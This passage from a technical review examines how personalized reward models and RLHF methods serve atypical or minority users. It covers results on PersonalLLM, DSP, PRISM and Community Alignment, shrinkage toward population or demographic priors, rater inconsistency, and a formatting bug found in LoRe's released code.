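With 20 pairs and 100 users, each user requires 20 × 99 = 1,980 checks. Real raters see different pairs, so researchers usually can't run these checks on them.

The first dataset has 100 simulated users from PersonalLLM, each with 20 training pairs and 20 test pairs. Each pair contains the responses the user scores highest and lowest out of eight. The minority is the 15 users with the lowest support rates.

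The second dataset, DSP, has five responses to each prompt, four in distinct styles and one plain. Each of 500 simulated users always prefers one type of response. 60% prefer academic responses, 25% prefer business responses, and three minorities of 5% each prefer literary, entertaining and plain responses. A user's support rate is the share of users who prefer the same type. Each pair compares the user's favorite response with one of the other four, chosen at random.

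### Accuracy for minority and majority users

The researchers trained each method on the same 4-billion-parameter language model. GPO is Group Preference Optimization, the few-example method from the cold-start tests.

| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for all | 56.67% | 87.88% | 31.47% | 78.76% |
| VPL | 50.33% | 86.71% | 30.91% | 77.18% |
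| GPO | 34.00% | 88.82% | 33.73% | 78.22% |
| P-RLHF | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |

On PersonalLLM, two personalization methods, GPO and VPL, were less accurate for minority users than a single reward model that treats all users alike. GPO got fewer than half of the 300 minority test pairs right. That was 68 fewer than the single model, although GPO got 16 more of the 1,700 majority pairs right. VPL got 19 fewer minority pairs right than the single model, a small enough difference that it could be partly due to chance.

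VPL and GPO were about as inaccurate as the single reward model for minority users on DSP. A model that ignored the user and ranked the five response types by popularity would be 25% accurate for these users. It would be wrong whenever the alternative to their preferred response was academic or business, which is half of the time, and right in half of the remaining cases. Accuracies of 31% to 34% are not far above 25%, so VPL and GPO hardly personalized for minority users.

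P-RLHF, which learns a separate vector for each user, did much better, but it still left a gap of 19 points between minority and majority users on PersonalLLM and 9 points on DSP. *PAFO* also fits a line relating users' accuracy to their support rate. On PersonalLLM, for each 10-point decrease in support rate, accuracy falls by 7.7 points under a single reward model, 8.0 under GPO and 5.2 under P-RLHF. These figures are for users in the training data, so they exclude any further loss during a cold start.

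### What sharing a model costs the minority

To test whether minority users are simply harder to predict, the researchers trained the P-RLHF model further on minority users' choices alone. Its accuracy for the minority rose from 70.33% to 86.67% on PersonalLLM and from 69.67% to 82.73% on DSP. Its accuracy for the majority fell to 74.47% on PersonalLLM and 49.41% on DSP.

These minorities' tastes are about as easy to learn as the majority's. On PersonalLLM, the specialist's accuracy on the minority is within three points of P-RLHF's accuracy on the majority, and on DSP it is higher. The specialist is the same size as the shared model and had no new choices to learn from, so sharing a model with the majority lowered accuracy for minority users by roughly 16 points on PersonalLLM and 13 on DSP.

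Those figures may overstate what a better shared model could recover. Some of the specialist's advantage comes from predicting only minority users, which means it never has to infer which group a user belongs to. It also pools the choices of all the minority users it trains on. The 16 points therefore measure the loss from sharing a model with the majority, and don't show that an atypical user would do better with a model trained on 20 choices of their own.

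### Combining specialists in one model

Deploying a separate model for each group would require knowing every user's group, which a developer usually doesn't. PAFO instead trains a single model to imitate the specialists, a technique called distillation:

1. Train one model on everyone's choices, giving it a learned vector for each user and some examples of responses that the user liked. This model serves as the majority specialist.
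2. Copy the model and train the copy further on a minority group's choices, to make a specialist for that group.
3. For each training pair, take the score difference between the chosen and rejected responses from the specialist for that user's group, and convert it to a probability with the sigmoid.
4. Start the final model as a copy of a minority specialist and train it to match these probabilities on pairs from all groups.
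5. Add the ordinary log loss on users' actual choices, to keep the final model close to the data.

Developers need group labels only for training. The final model relies on the user's vector and past choices.

Each pair changes the final model in proportion to the difference between the probabilities that the specialist and the final model give to the user's choice. If Ben's specialist gives his choice 90% and the final model gives it 40%, the difference is 50 percentage points. For a majority user whose choice gets 90% from the specialist and 88% from the final model, the difference is 2 points. Training therefore changes the model most for the group whose predictions fall furthest short of its specialist's.

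The aim is a Pareto improvement, with no group worse off. The paper proves that the distillation step roughly follows a direction that improves results for every group, assuming that a specialist always gives the user's actual choice at least as high a probability as the final model does. This assumption may not hold for every pair.

The table compares the result with two simpler remedies applied to P-RLHF. One adds a penalty for unequal rewards across users, and the other gives more weight to minority users' errors.

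| Training | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |
| Fairness penalty | 71.33% | 90.06% | 69.13% | 78.98% |
| Extra weight for minorities | 73.33% | 90.12% | 72.73% | 76.38% |
| PAFO | 75.00% | 91.06% | 74.47% | 78.72% |
| Minority specialist | 86.67% | 74.47% | 82.73% | 49.41% |

PAFO was more accurate than P-RLHF for both groups on both datasets. It closed 29% of the gap between P-RLHF and the minority specialist on PersonalLLM and 37% on DSP, leaving gaps of about 12 and 8 points. The PersonalLLM gain is only 14 more correct predictions across fifteen users, and the paper gives no error bars. The DSP gain is similar in size but more trustworthy because it comes from 75 minority users.

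In one DSP example, a user who likes literary responses asks for three things a person needs for a successful job hunt, and the two candidate responses are a rhyming answer and a numbered list. P-RLHF scores the rhyming answer 3.77 below the list, which implies a 2% chance that this user picks it, while PAFO scores it 0.66 above the list, which implies a 66% chance.

Choosing the right teacher for each pair seems to matter. With the majority specialist as the teacher for everyone, minority accuracy was 71.33% on PersonalLLM and 69.60% on DSP, about the same as with P-RLHF.

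### Reweighting had a weak test

The simplest remedy is to give minority users extra weight. On PersonalLLM, this raised accuracy for both groups and achieved almost two-thirds of PAFO's gain for the minority. On DSP, it raised minority accuracy by 3 points but lowered majority accuracy by 2.

The researchers tested only a narrow range of weights on minority users' errors (1.1, 1.2 and 1.3). With 15% of users in the minority, a weight of 1.3 raises their share of the total loss to only 19%. Giving the two groups equal influence would require a weight of about 5.7. The researchers also chose the weight that reduced performance least for the majority while still improving fairness. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how much reweighting could help minorities if a developer accepted a larger drop in performance for the majority.

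The max-min objective of *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) does allow such losses, but Mukherjee and colleagues found that the minority needs about 20% of the data to get near parity with the majority under this objective. Each minority type in DSP has 5% of the data.

### One unusual user among eight

*When Personalization Meets Reality* examines one atypical user. Its version of PersonalLLM has eight users, each with the preferences of one existing reward model. A majority vote among the eight predicts most users' choices well, with up to 93% accuracy, but it predicts user 8's choices only 33% of the time. The table compares accuracy for user 8 with the average for the other seven.

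| Method | User 8 | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for all | 35% | 77% |
| User's ID added to the prompt | 36% | 79% |
| VPL | 35% | 77% |
| P-RLHF | 57% | 88% |
| Separate model for each user | 71% | 82% |
| GPO | 81% | 71% |

Telling the model which user is asking made almost no difference to the results for user 8. VPL's results matched the single reward model's to two decimal places for all eight users, which is what a fully collapsed encoder would produce.

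P-RLHF raised accuracy for user 8 from 35% to 57%, which was still 14 points below the 71% that a separate model achieved. It beat separate models for six of the other seven users, so its average over all eight was higher, at 84% compared with 81%. Shrinkage theory predicts this combination of a higher average and a loss for the minority user.

GPO was the most accurate method for user 8, at 81%, even though it was the least accurate for minorities in PAFO's PersonalLLM test. It also fell below 50% for two of the other users, including one whose choices a single reward model predicted 82% of the time. So GPO's errors here don't follow the majority's preferences in any simple way. The amount of data may explain some of the difference between the two papers, since the eight users supplied far more choices each than the 20 in PAFO's training data. But one atypical user in one experiment is too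 little evidence for a firmer conclusion.

### A second pull during policy training

The next stage, in which developers train the language model to write responses that score well, could favor some users too. In a widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the language model writes several responses to a prompt, and each response's reward becomes an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward in the batch) / standard deviation of rewards in the batch

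Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. ("Group" in the method's name means this batch of responses, not a group of users.)

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) argues that this normalization favors dominant preferences. In its example, a user's reward for a response is a·f + b plus noise, where f is the response's quality, a is how strongly the reward responds to quality, and b is a baseline. Subtracting the mean removes b. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all users on the same scale, but it scales the noise along with the signal. If quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between advantage and quality is 0.89 for a user with a = 2 and 0.45 for a user with a = 0.5. The language model therefore learns more from users whose rewards separate good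 responses sharply from bad ones.

Nothing in this example depends on how many users share a preference. That number could still matter for atypical users, because shrinkage flattens their rewards. When the reward model estimates Ben's score difference as close to zero instead of −2.2, his rewards for short and long answers are nearly the same, and noise dominates his advantages. Common preferences also account for more of the training batches.

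The proposed fix, P-GRPO, sorts users into preference clusters and compares each reward with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier rewards in the same cluster. Suppose three responses receive rewards of 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32 in a cluster with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20. GRPO turns these small differences into advantages of −1.2, 0 and +1.2, while P-GRPO gives −0.1, 0 and +0.1. If all three responses received 0.60 instead, GRPO would give each an advantage of zero, while P-GRPO would give each +1.5 because 0.60 is well above the cluster's mean.

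Wang and colleagues tested this partly on MovieLens, a dataset of real people's film ratings. A language model had to pick the next film a person watched from four options, and P-GRPO raised its accuracy from 63.79% to 65.77%. On music reviews by seven invented personas, a measure of word overlap with the reference reviews rose from 0.608 to 0.627. On two other datasets, of book reviews and music descriptions, a language model used as a judge preferred P-GRPO's text in every cluster. The gains on MovieLens disappeared when users were assigned to clusters at random, so the method depends on meaningful clusters.

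It is less clear that the gains come from protecting minorities. All responses in a batch are for the same user, so GRPO never compares Ana's rewards with Ben's directly. P-GRPO also doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio of each user's rewards, which was the problem in the example. A steadier baseline for each cluster could improve training for everyone, and the main results don't show whether small clusters gained more than large ones.

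### How much the simulated population decides

PersonalLLM has a setting that controls how much users differ, with lower values making them differ more. Zollo and colleagues used 0.05 in their own experiments and found that at 0.01 users already clustered very tightly around the ten underlying reward models. PAFO uses 0.001 to create stronger differences. At that value, a typical user puts more than 99% of the weight on one reward model, so the 100 users are close to ten users repeated about ten times each. The fifteen minority users are probably copies of the one or two reward models that agree least with the others.

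This could bias the results in either direction. Such sharply divided tastes make a shared model's errors larger than they would be if most people differed by degree. But each minority user also has several near-copies in the training data, so a specialist model can learn their common taste from a few hundred choices. Real atypical users may have little in common, and grouping them would then help much less.

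There is some evidence that the benchmark's populations resemble real ones. When Zollo and colleagues put survey questions to their simulated users, the spread of answers matched US public opinion with a score of 0.839 out of 1, higher than the score of any language model in the comparison. This suggests that the overall mix of opinions is realistic, but it doesn't show that real people hold the particular combinations of tastes found in the simulated minority. The match could also be worse at the extreme setting used in PAFO.

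Simulated users can also be unrealistically consistent. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* simulates minority users who always prefer the shorter response. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a choice that never varies implies an infinite score difference, so the ideal response for these users is empty, and the trained model behaved accordingly. Real people who like brevity would stop choosing the shorter response well before it became empty.

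Inconsistent choices by users would shrink the measured gap between groups. If users contradict their true preferences in 10% of test choices, every accuracy moves toward 50%, and P-RLHF's gap on PersonalLLM falls from 19 points to 15. At 25%, it falls to 9.5. Yet the actual loss to minority users could grow, because inconsistent training choices give a model weaker evidence for departing from the common pattern. Pairs of a user's best and worst responses out of eight are also unusually easy, and real users would probably be less consistent on closer pairs.

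Finally, the researchers decided in advance that there would be minorities. Any population has a 15% with the lowest support rates, even if everyone in it wants nearly the same thing, and the researchers assigned DSP's 5% groups themselves. The one comparable result from real raters shows a much smaller difference. On PRISM, the accuracy of *P-GenRM* was almost the same whether groups or samples were weighted equally.

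## What data from real raters show

Among simulated users, sharing a model with the majority lowered accuracy for minority users by 13 to 16 percentage points. But when Eldagla and colleagues removed all personalization from a reward model trained on real people's choices, it predicted new choices as well as before. Either real raters have few stable individual preferences that a population prior could override, or the model failed to learn them.

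### Removing the personal part of a reward model

The method, Reward Basis Decomposition, uses a shared basis, as LoRe does, but splits each user's weights in two:

r(x, y, u) = Σₖ (pₖ + δᵤₖ) · bₖ(x, y)

Here bₖ is the k-th basis function, pₖ is the weight the population gives it, and δᵤₖ is user u's deviation from that weight. Both pₖ and δᵤₖ can be negative, so Ben can penalize what Ana rewards. Training minimizes a pooled loss with separate penalties on the size of the population's rewards and of the personal deviations. The penalty on deviations shrinks each user's weights toward the population weights.

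Setting every personal deviation δ to zero gives everyone the same reward model, so the change in accuracy measures what the personal part contributes. The test on Community Alignment used 200 people who had judged English-language responses, with a median of 225 pairs each. Removing all the deviations changed held-out accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across random seeds and numbers of basis functions.

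A penalty strong enough to keep every deviation near zero could have produced this result. The researchers therefore tried nine penalty strengths, including zero, and the personal part never made a reliable difference. It also didn't help for the 141 people with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a user's own weights predicted that user's choices no better than the weights of a randomly chosen other user.

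Next, the researchers fitted the basis and population weights to 140 people, then, for 60 new people, estimated only the deviations. The table shows accuracy for the new people, with standard deviations over three seeds.

| Choices from each new user | Population weights only | With personal deviations | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
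| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adapting to a new user never beat treating that user as average. The losses from adapting are small and uncertain, but they are what shrinkage theory predicts if users barely differ. In that case, giving any weight to a user's few choices mostly adds noise.

The population weights, which capture preferences people share, scored about 3 points higher than the original reward model's 63.8% on people they had not been fitted to. In another test, the researchers split 941 people into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The direction from one half predicted the other half's choices within 0.2 points of that half's own direction.

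These averages could hide large gains for a few atypical users. If 1% of users (two people in a sample of 200) gained 20 points from their personal weights and nobody else gained, average accuracy would rise by only 0.2 points, about the size of the variation between runs. The result is good evidence against large gains for many users, but weak evidence about the few users with very unusual tastes.

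### Could the method have found individual preferences?

To check whether their method would detect individual preferences if they existed, Eldagla and colleagues tested it on an artificial dataset in which they had planted some. In this dataset, 60 simulated users judged the same pool of responses according to different combinations of ten concepts. In 37% of the pairs, at least two users preferred different responses. A single reward direction for everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices correctly, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four seeds, a user's own direction outperformed another user's by 40 points, compared with about zero on the real data.

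On this dataset, forbidding negative weights also hurt performance when there was only one basis function. LoRe was at chance because it could only give every user the same ranking, while Reward Basis Decomposition reached 89%. LoRe needed two functions to match it.

The other test used PRISM's real pairs, with 15 per user. In the numerical representation of each pair, the researchers replaced whatever lay along one direction with a signal they added. Half of the users preferred one end of that direction and half preferred the other. The signal was half the typical size of the difference between two responses. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so 15 pairs can be enough to recover a preference of this kind.

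But the planted preferences were easy to find. They were strong, and the simulated users in the artificial dataset never judged pairs they were nearly indifferent between. The PRISM test had only two types of user, both common, so the model could learn each user's taste from hundreds of others who shared it. The researchers tested no signal strength between zero and the one that worked well, so we don't know how weak a preference the method could detect.

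More importantly, the planted preferences were directions in the model's own representation of the responses, which came from a frozen reward model trained on other people's choices. Both tests would have succeeded even if that representation lacked the features that distinguish one real person's taste from another's.

### The bug behind LoRe's published accuracy

LoRe's original results seemed to show strong individual preferences in PRISM. Bose and colleagues reported 71.0% accuracy for new users after an average of fewer than four examples per user, compared with 61.0% for a single reward model. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code, they found a formatting error that could inflate such figures.

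The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected text appeared inside brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the chosen response from the punctuation alone. The held-out pairs had the same flaw, so testing on them didn't expose it. After the researchers formatted both responses the same way, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, roughly the accuracy of the original reward model. They say they traced the discrepancy with the published figures to this preprocessing through private correspondence with LoRe's developers.

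It is less clear how the bug produced the published numbers, since 98% is far above the 71.0% in the paper. Still, the ten-point gain on PRISM is no longer reliable evidence of individual taste. On corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe memorized individual training choices but didn't generalize from them. It predicted 99.5% of those choices but only 61% of held-out ones, about 3 points below the original reward model.

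### People use the rating scale differently

Real raters do differ measurably in how they use a rating scale. PRISM participants rated responses from 0 to 100, and some gave high scores to nearly everything while others rarely did. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models each rating as

rating = a · r(x, y) + b + noise

where r is the score from a reward model shared by everyone, b is the rater's baseline, and a is how many rating points the rater gives for each extra point of reward. The method fits a and b to each rater's own ratings, then shrinks each one toward the population mean with the usual data weight.

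| Fit | Typical error on held-out ratings | Change from one fit for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One a and b for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Each rater's own data alone | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Each rater's data with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

(Errors are root mean squared errors on the 100-point scale, for 1,394 raters.)

These results fit shrinkage theory well. Raters' baselines have an estimated standard deviation of about 11 points, and the noise in one rating is about 23.5 points, so with five ratings, a rater's own data gets about half the weight in estimating their baseline. Shrunken fits beat a single fit for everyone from five ratings onward, while fits to each rater's own data needed 20 to match it. With only three ratings, the shrunken fits did worse than the single fit.

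Shrinkage gave a lower error than a fit to the rater's own data alone for 77% of raters. Raj also reports that the shrunken fit was worse than the single population fit for 28% of raters, and interprets this as harm that shrinkage may do to unusual raters. But those raters were harmed by moving away from the population fit, which is most likely to happen to typical raters or by chance. The pull toward the mean could have harmed only raters whose shrunken fit was worse than the fit to their own data. At most 23% of raters were in that group, and some of those results will also be due to chance, because there were so few ratings to test on.

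The individual adjustments multiply the shared model's score by a and add b, so they can reverse the order of two responses only if a is negative. If the shared model scores two responses 1 and 2, a strict rater with a = 10 and b = 30 is predicted to rate them 40 and 50, and a generous rater with a = 5 and b = 60 is predicted to rate them 65 and 70. After shrinkage, a was negative for one of 1,394 raters, and only slightly. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without the individual adjustments.

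Almost no values of a are negative, which means that almost no PRISM rater's ratings run clearly against the shared model overall. However, shrinkage toward a positive mean also makes negative values rarer. A rater who dislikes bullet points but otherwise shares common tastes would still have a positive a.

The adjustments can change how confident the model is in each choice. Average log loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, but most raters gained little, and the median change was close to zero. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual baselines on difficult pairs. This is puzzling, because the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one response's score from the other's, which cancels the baseline, b. Only the parameter a can affect the predicted probability, and its estimated correlation with b is 0.09.

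Most of the reduction in rating error is also unrelated to which responses people like. Adjusting only the baseline, which reflects how generously a person rates, lowered the error by 7.46%, while adjusting only *a* lowered it by 0.74%. A baseline adjustment helped even after Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information. When the test ratings came from conversations that the fit hadn't included, the full method's gain fell from 8.58% to 5.88%, which suggests that a person's baseline depends partly on the conversation.

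### Accuracy across groups of similar users

If the population prior were hurting atypical users in PRISM, accuracy might be lower for some groups of users than for others. *P-GenRM* provides a test of this. Its reward model is a language model that reads three of a user's past choices, writes a description of what the user seems to want, and scores responses against that description. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 50 clusters, which they call user prototypes.

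The model's accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across these groups, but these figures give no sign that it is more accurate for some prototypes than for others. The standard deviation across groups was 4.0 points, and the median group had only 105 samples. If the true accuracy were 65% everywhere, chance alone would give groups of that size a standard deviation of about 4.7 points.

A small prototype isn't necessarily atypical, because the descriptions depend on the situation as well as the user. One user's description emphasized concrete suggestions for a question about music and gave more weight to philosophical openness for one about moral responsibility. A prototype with 18 samples might consist of ordinary preferences in an unusual kind of conversation, while one with 930 could include several people whose choices most others would reject. Support rates would identify those people directly,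 but PRISM has too few shared pairs to calculate them.

One result in the same paper seems to conflict with the absence of individual preferences. Averaging eight scores based on a user's own history gave 65.8% accuracy on PRISM, while averaging one score from each of eight similar users' histories gave 57.7%. An ordinary reward model with no information about the user reached 63.3%. If people's histories were interchangeable, replacing a user's history with those of similar users should have made little difference.

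The gap may have other causes. A user's own history can include earlier turns of the same conversation, which reveal the topic and what the user is trying to do. The model was also trained to rely on the history it receives, so an irrelevant history can mislead it, which would explain why its accuracy fell below that of the ordinary reward model. The benchmark contains only 720 PRISM users, whom its creators selected partly because their data looked suitable for personalization. Testing with the user's own choices from different conversations would help separate lasting tastes from context.

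### Noise, too little data or the wrong model

There are three main explanations for why Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | More choices from each user | A different model, same choices | The same user judges a pair twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement is mostly noise | No gain | No gain | Often chooses differently |
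| Too few choices per user | Gains appear | Gains only if it needs less data | Usually chooses the same |
| The model misses real preferences | Little gain | Gains appear | Usually chooses the same |

Too little data could plausibly explain the PRISM result. In the one-number model of preferences, a single choice has a noise variance of at least 4, so fifteen choices leave v at about 0.27. If users' true preferences had a standard deviation of 0.5, the best data weight would be a little under one half, and the model could learn only part of each person's taste. Learning several traits from the same fifteen choices would be harder.

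This explanation is weaker for Community Alignment, where the median user supplied about 135 training pairs. That many pairs would lower v to 0.03 and raise the data weight to about 0.9. Many pairs carry little information about any one trait, so the real v is probably higher and the real data weight lower. But if the explanation held, accuracy should at least have improved for the people with the most data, and it didn't.

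A dataset of Reddit summaries has far more data per person, with about 4,000 pairs from each of 40 raters. On new raters who had supplied 50 choices each, Bose and colleagues reported 66.7% for LoRe, 64.3% for a single reward model and 62.7% for VPL. LoRe's lead over the single model would be modest evidence for individual preferences, but it is unclear whether the formatting bug affected these figures too.

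The possibility that the model misses real preferences is harder to rule out. Reward Basis Decomposition gives each person one fixed direction in a frozen representation. It can't represent Ben's preference for short answers at work and long ones in the evening unless the representation combines length and context in the right way. P-GenRM can adjust its description of the user to each prompt. Its standard version beat the ordinary reward model by 2 points on PRISM and by 5.5 points on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots.

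Those gains may not come from knowledge of the user, because P-GenRM also reasons in writing before giving a score and is trained differently from the ordinary reward model. With a written persona for each user, the ordinary model's accuracy on PRISM was 62.8%, slightly lower than without one.

The limited range of responses in PRISM could also hide individual tastes, but the personal weights didn't help with Community Alignment's more varied responses either. Limited range is therefore a less convincing explanation for why the weights didn't help, although restricting the data to English may have removed some cultural variety.

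### How often raters repeat their own choices

The most direct way to measure noise is to ask people the same question twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should do this before they combine or personalize preferences. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to political questions varied almost at random when the same questions were repeated months later. These people had no stable opinion but answered anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues suspect that raters do something similar when judging unfamiliar or value-laden responses, but expect more stable choices when one response is clearly better.

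*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten participants judged the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had originally marked one response as only slightly better, their choices were so inconsistent that the researchers left such pairs out of their main tests.

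The 68% rate at which raters repeat their choices limits how accurate even a perfect model of each person could be. Ignoring ties, suppose a rater picks the favored response in every pair with the same probability a, independently each time. The rater then repeats a choice with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 68% when a is 80%, so no model could predict more than 80% of the choices. If instead the rater always picks the same response in some pairs and chooses at random in the rest, the limit is 68%. The true limit for this group would lie between the two.

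The population direction was about 63% accurate on PRISM and 67% on Community Alignment. If the same limits applied to those datasets, the room left for individual tastes and for common preferences the model hasn't learned would be somewhere between almost nothing and about 17 points. But 75 comparisons from ten people give a very rough estimate, and the participants were judging how well chatbots used stored memories about them, which may be harder or easier than judging ordinary responses.

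To separate taste from noise, researchers also need to know how often two different people agree on the same pair. If each choice is independent, the variance between people in the probability of picking a given response is half the difference between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other. For example, if those rates were 68% and 60%, the variance would be 0.04, or a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which would be enough for a personalized model to learn. If both rates were 68%, there would be no individual preferences to find. Community Alignment already has many pairs that several people judged, so asking some of those people again would show how often they agree with themselves.

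*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) studies what people want household and other robots to do unprompted. Every participant judges the same 20 scenarios twice, and the researchers give more weight to participants who make the same decisions both times. Their consistency measure also counts actions that a participant rejects both times, so scores can be high even when choices change. Someone who picks one action out of ten, and a different one the next time, still scores 80% because they rejected the other eight twice.

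Filtering or weighting raters by consistency can make a large difference. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority judgment about harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the inconsistency was biased in particular directions, so collecting more ratings wouldn't average it out. An atypical user like Ben would pass a filter that checks whether raters repeat their own choices, but a filter that removes people who often disagree with the majority would discard the data from which a model could learn his tastes.

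## Demographic attributes or individual history as the starting guess

Real raters supply few choices and often contradict themselves, so a developer may look for other information about a new user, such as age, gender or country. The system can then start from the average preferences of people who share those attributes instead of the average of everyone. In a banking example from *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a language model estimates how much a customer cares about a credit card's interest rate, fees and rewards, given only that he is a 50-year-old man with an income of about $40,000.

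### Shrinking toward a group mean

In the shrinkage formula, a group prior replaces the mean of all users with the mean of the user's group, and the variance across all users, T, with the variance within the group, W. Because T is W plus the variance between group means, W is smaller, and the weight on the user's own data falls from T/(T + v) to W/(W + v).

Suppose half of users are young and half are old. Preferences for detail average −1 among the young and +1 among the old, with a variance of 0.25 within each group, so T is 1.25. A second population has the same T, but its group means are only −0.1 and +0.1. The table gives the average squared error when one choice has a noise variance of 4, as before.

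| Group means | Shrinkage target | No choices | 4 choices | 15 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | Population mean | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| −1 and +1 | Group mean | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| −0.1 and +0.1 | Population mean | 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| −0.1 and +0.1 | Group mean | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

The group prior helps a lot when groups differ widely and their members are alike, but it makes almost no difference when most of the variation is within groups.

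The group prior hurts people who are atypical of their group. In the first population, an old user with no preference about length has a true value of 0, which matches the population mean, but the group mean is 1. After fifteen choices, the user's expected squared error is 0.33 with the group prior and 0.18 with the population prior. The group prior also gives the user's own choices less weight, 48% instead of 82%, because preferences vary less among old users than across the whole population. So atypical users must give the most feedback in the groups where this method works best on average.

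### The same formula in testing and hiring

In the 1920s, the psychometrician Truman Kelley proposed a formula for estimating a person's true test score:

estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group mean

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, so it is the same quantity as the data weight. With a reliability of 0.8, someone who scores 110 gets an estimate of 108 if their group averages 100, but 106 if it averages 90.

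The economist Edmund Phelps applied the same reasoning to hiring in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972). An employer has an imperfect test of productivity and knows each applicant's race or sex. If average productivity differs between groups, the employer's best prediction differs for two applicants from different groups with the same score, even if the employer dislikes neither group. Economists call this statistical discrimination. It can also arise when the averages are equal but the test is noisier for one group, because high scorers from that group then get less credit for their scores.

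People disagree about whether this is unfair. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain argued in 1977 that if employers pay workers according to such predictions, each group's average pay still matches its average productivity. But an applicant can be rated lower than someone with the same score because of other people's results, and a group's lower average may result from past discrimination.

This objection partly applies to preferences. Two users who have made identical choices would get different answers because of their age or gender, although Ana and Ben aren't competing for one job and Ben can correct a wrong guess with his later choices. The case of the noisier test also applies: if the shared features describe one group's tastes poorly, the model treats its members' choices as noisier, and shrinkage gives those choices less weight.

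### How much attributes explain

Raj tested whether six attributes of PRISM participants (age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency) were linked to the baseline and slope that the PEBS method fits to each rater. After a correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and the baseline remained significant, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance in baselines. The fitted baselines contain some noise, so gender may explain slightly more of the true differences. But the baseline doesn't affect which of two responses a rater prefers.

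In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) examined ten datasets in which people judged qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony in short texts. They used a regression to separate the effect of the text from that of "persona variables", which include demographics and, in some datasets, attitudes and habits. These variables explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in judgments. By comparison, in a survey about the 2012 US presidential election, such variables explained 72% of the variance in how people voted.

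The low figures probably understate how useful attributes could be for a group prior. The total variance includes differences between texts and each person's inconsistency, which no personal attribute could explain. Hu and Collier also used a simple linear model without interactions between attributes. However, the highest of the ten figures and the figure for voting both come from data that included attitudes and behavior as well as demographics, so a system that knew only age and gender would do worse.

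Demographic attributes also predict some answers better than others. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) found that age, gender, education and job details predict most workplace attitudes poorly but job satisfaction reasonably well. A group prior might therefore help predict which answers about party politics a user prefers, but be almost useless for predicting whether they like bullet points.

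### Attributes compared with individual records

Even when attributes improve predictions, the model may be using them to identify individuals. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual ratings of texts, using the same kind of scoring layer as a reward model. Their five datasets contain 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people in the US. The model received each text along with the rater's attributes (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

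For new texts rated by people in the training data, attributes improved predictions somewhat and ID numbers improved them much more. Using both was no better than using ID numbers alone. For people who weren't in the training data, attributes barely improved on predictions from the text alone.

The researchers then compared raters who had a unique combination of attributes with raters whose combination was common. The gains from using attributes were mostly among the unique raters, whose combination identified them individually. The model had learned how each of those people rates, but hardly anything about how people of their age or education rate. Testing on the same people used for training can therefore make a group prior look useful even when it would fail for new users.

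*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared attributes with past ratings for 1,307 PRISM participants. It started from a shared model that ordered 65.8% of response pairs correctly, then added one kind of information at a time.

| Information added | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Demographics and experience with language models | −0.55 |
| Stated importance of seven qualities, such as factuality | −0.23 |
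| Personal weights learned from the user's other conversations | −0.02 |
| Written requests and comments from the user's other conversations | +0.13 |
| No personal information, but a better shared model | +1.11 |

Demographics made predictions worse (95% interval −0.85 to −0.26). The system had learned the effect of each attribute from other participants, so some of the group differences were probably noise that didn't carry over to new people. Past ratings neither helped nor hurt. Only the written comments gave a gain whose interval excluded zero, and that interval isn't corrected for multiple comparisons.

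The comparison is uneven because the personal weights used feedback from each participant, while the attributes required none. Participants had a median of six conversations, so the weights typically came from their other five or so conversations. When past ratings came only from earlier conversations, the gains stayed small however many there were. A fairer test would take the same new users and compare their attributes with their first choice, first two choices and so on.

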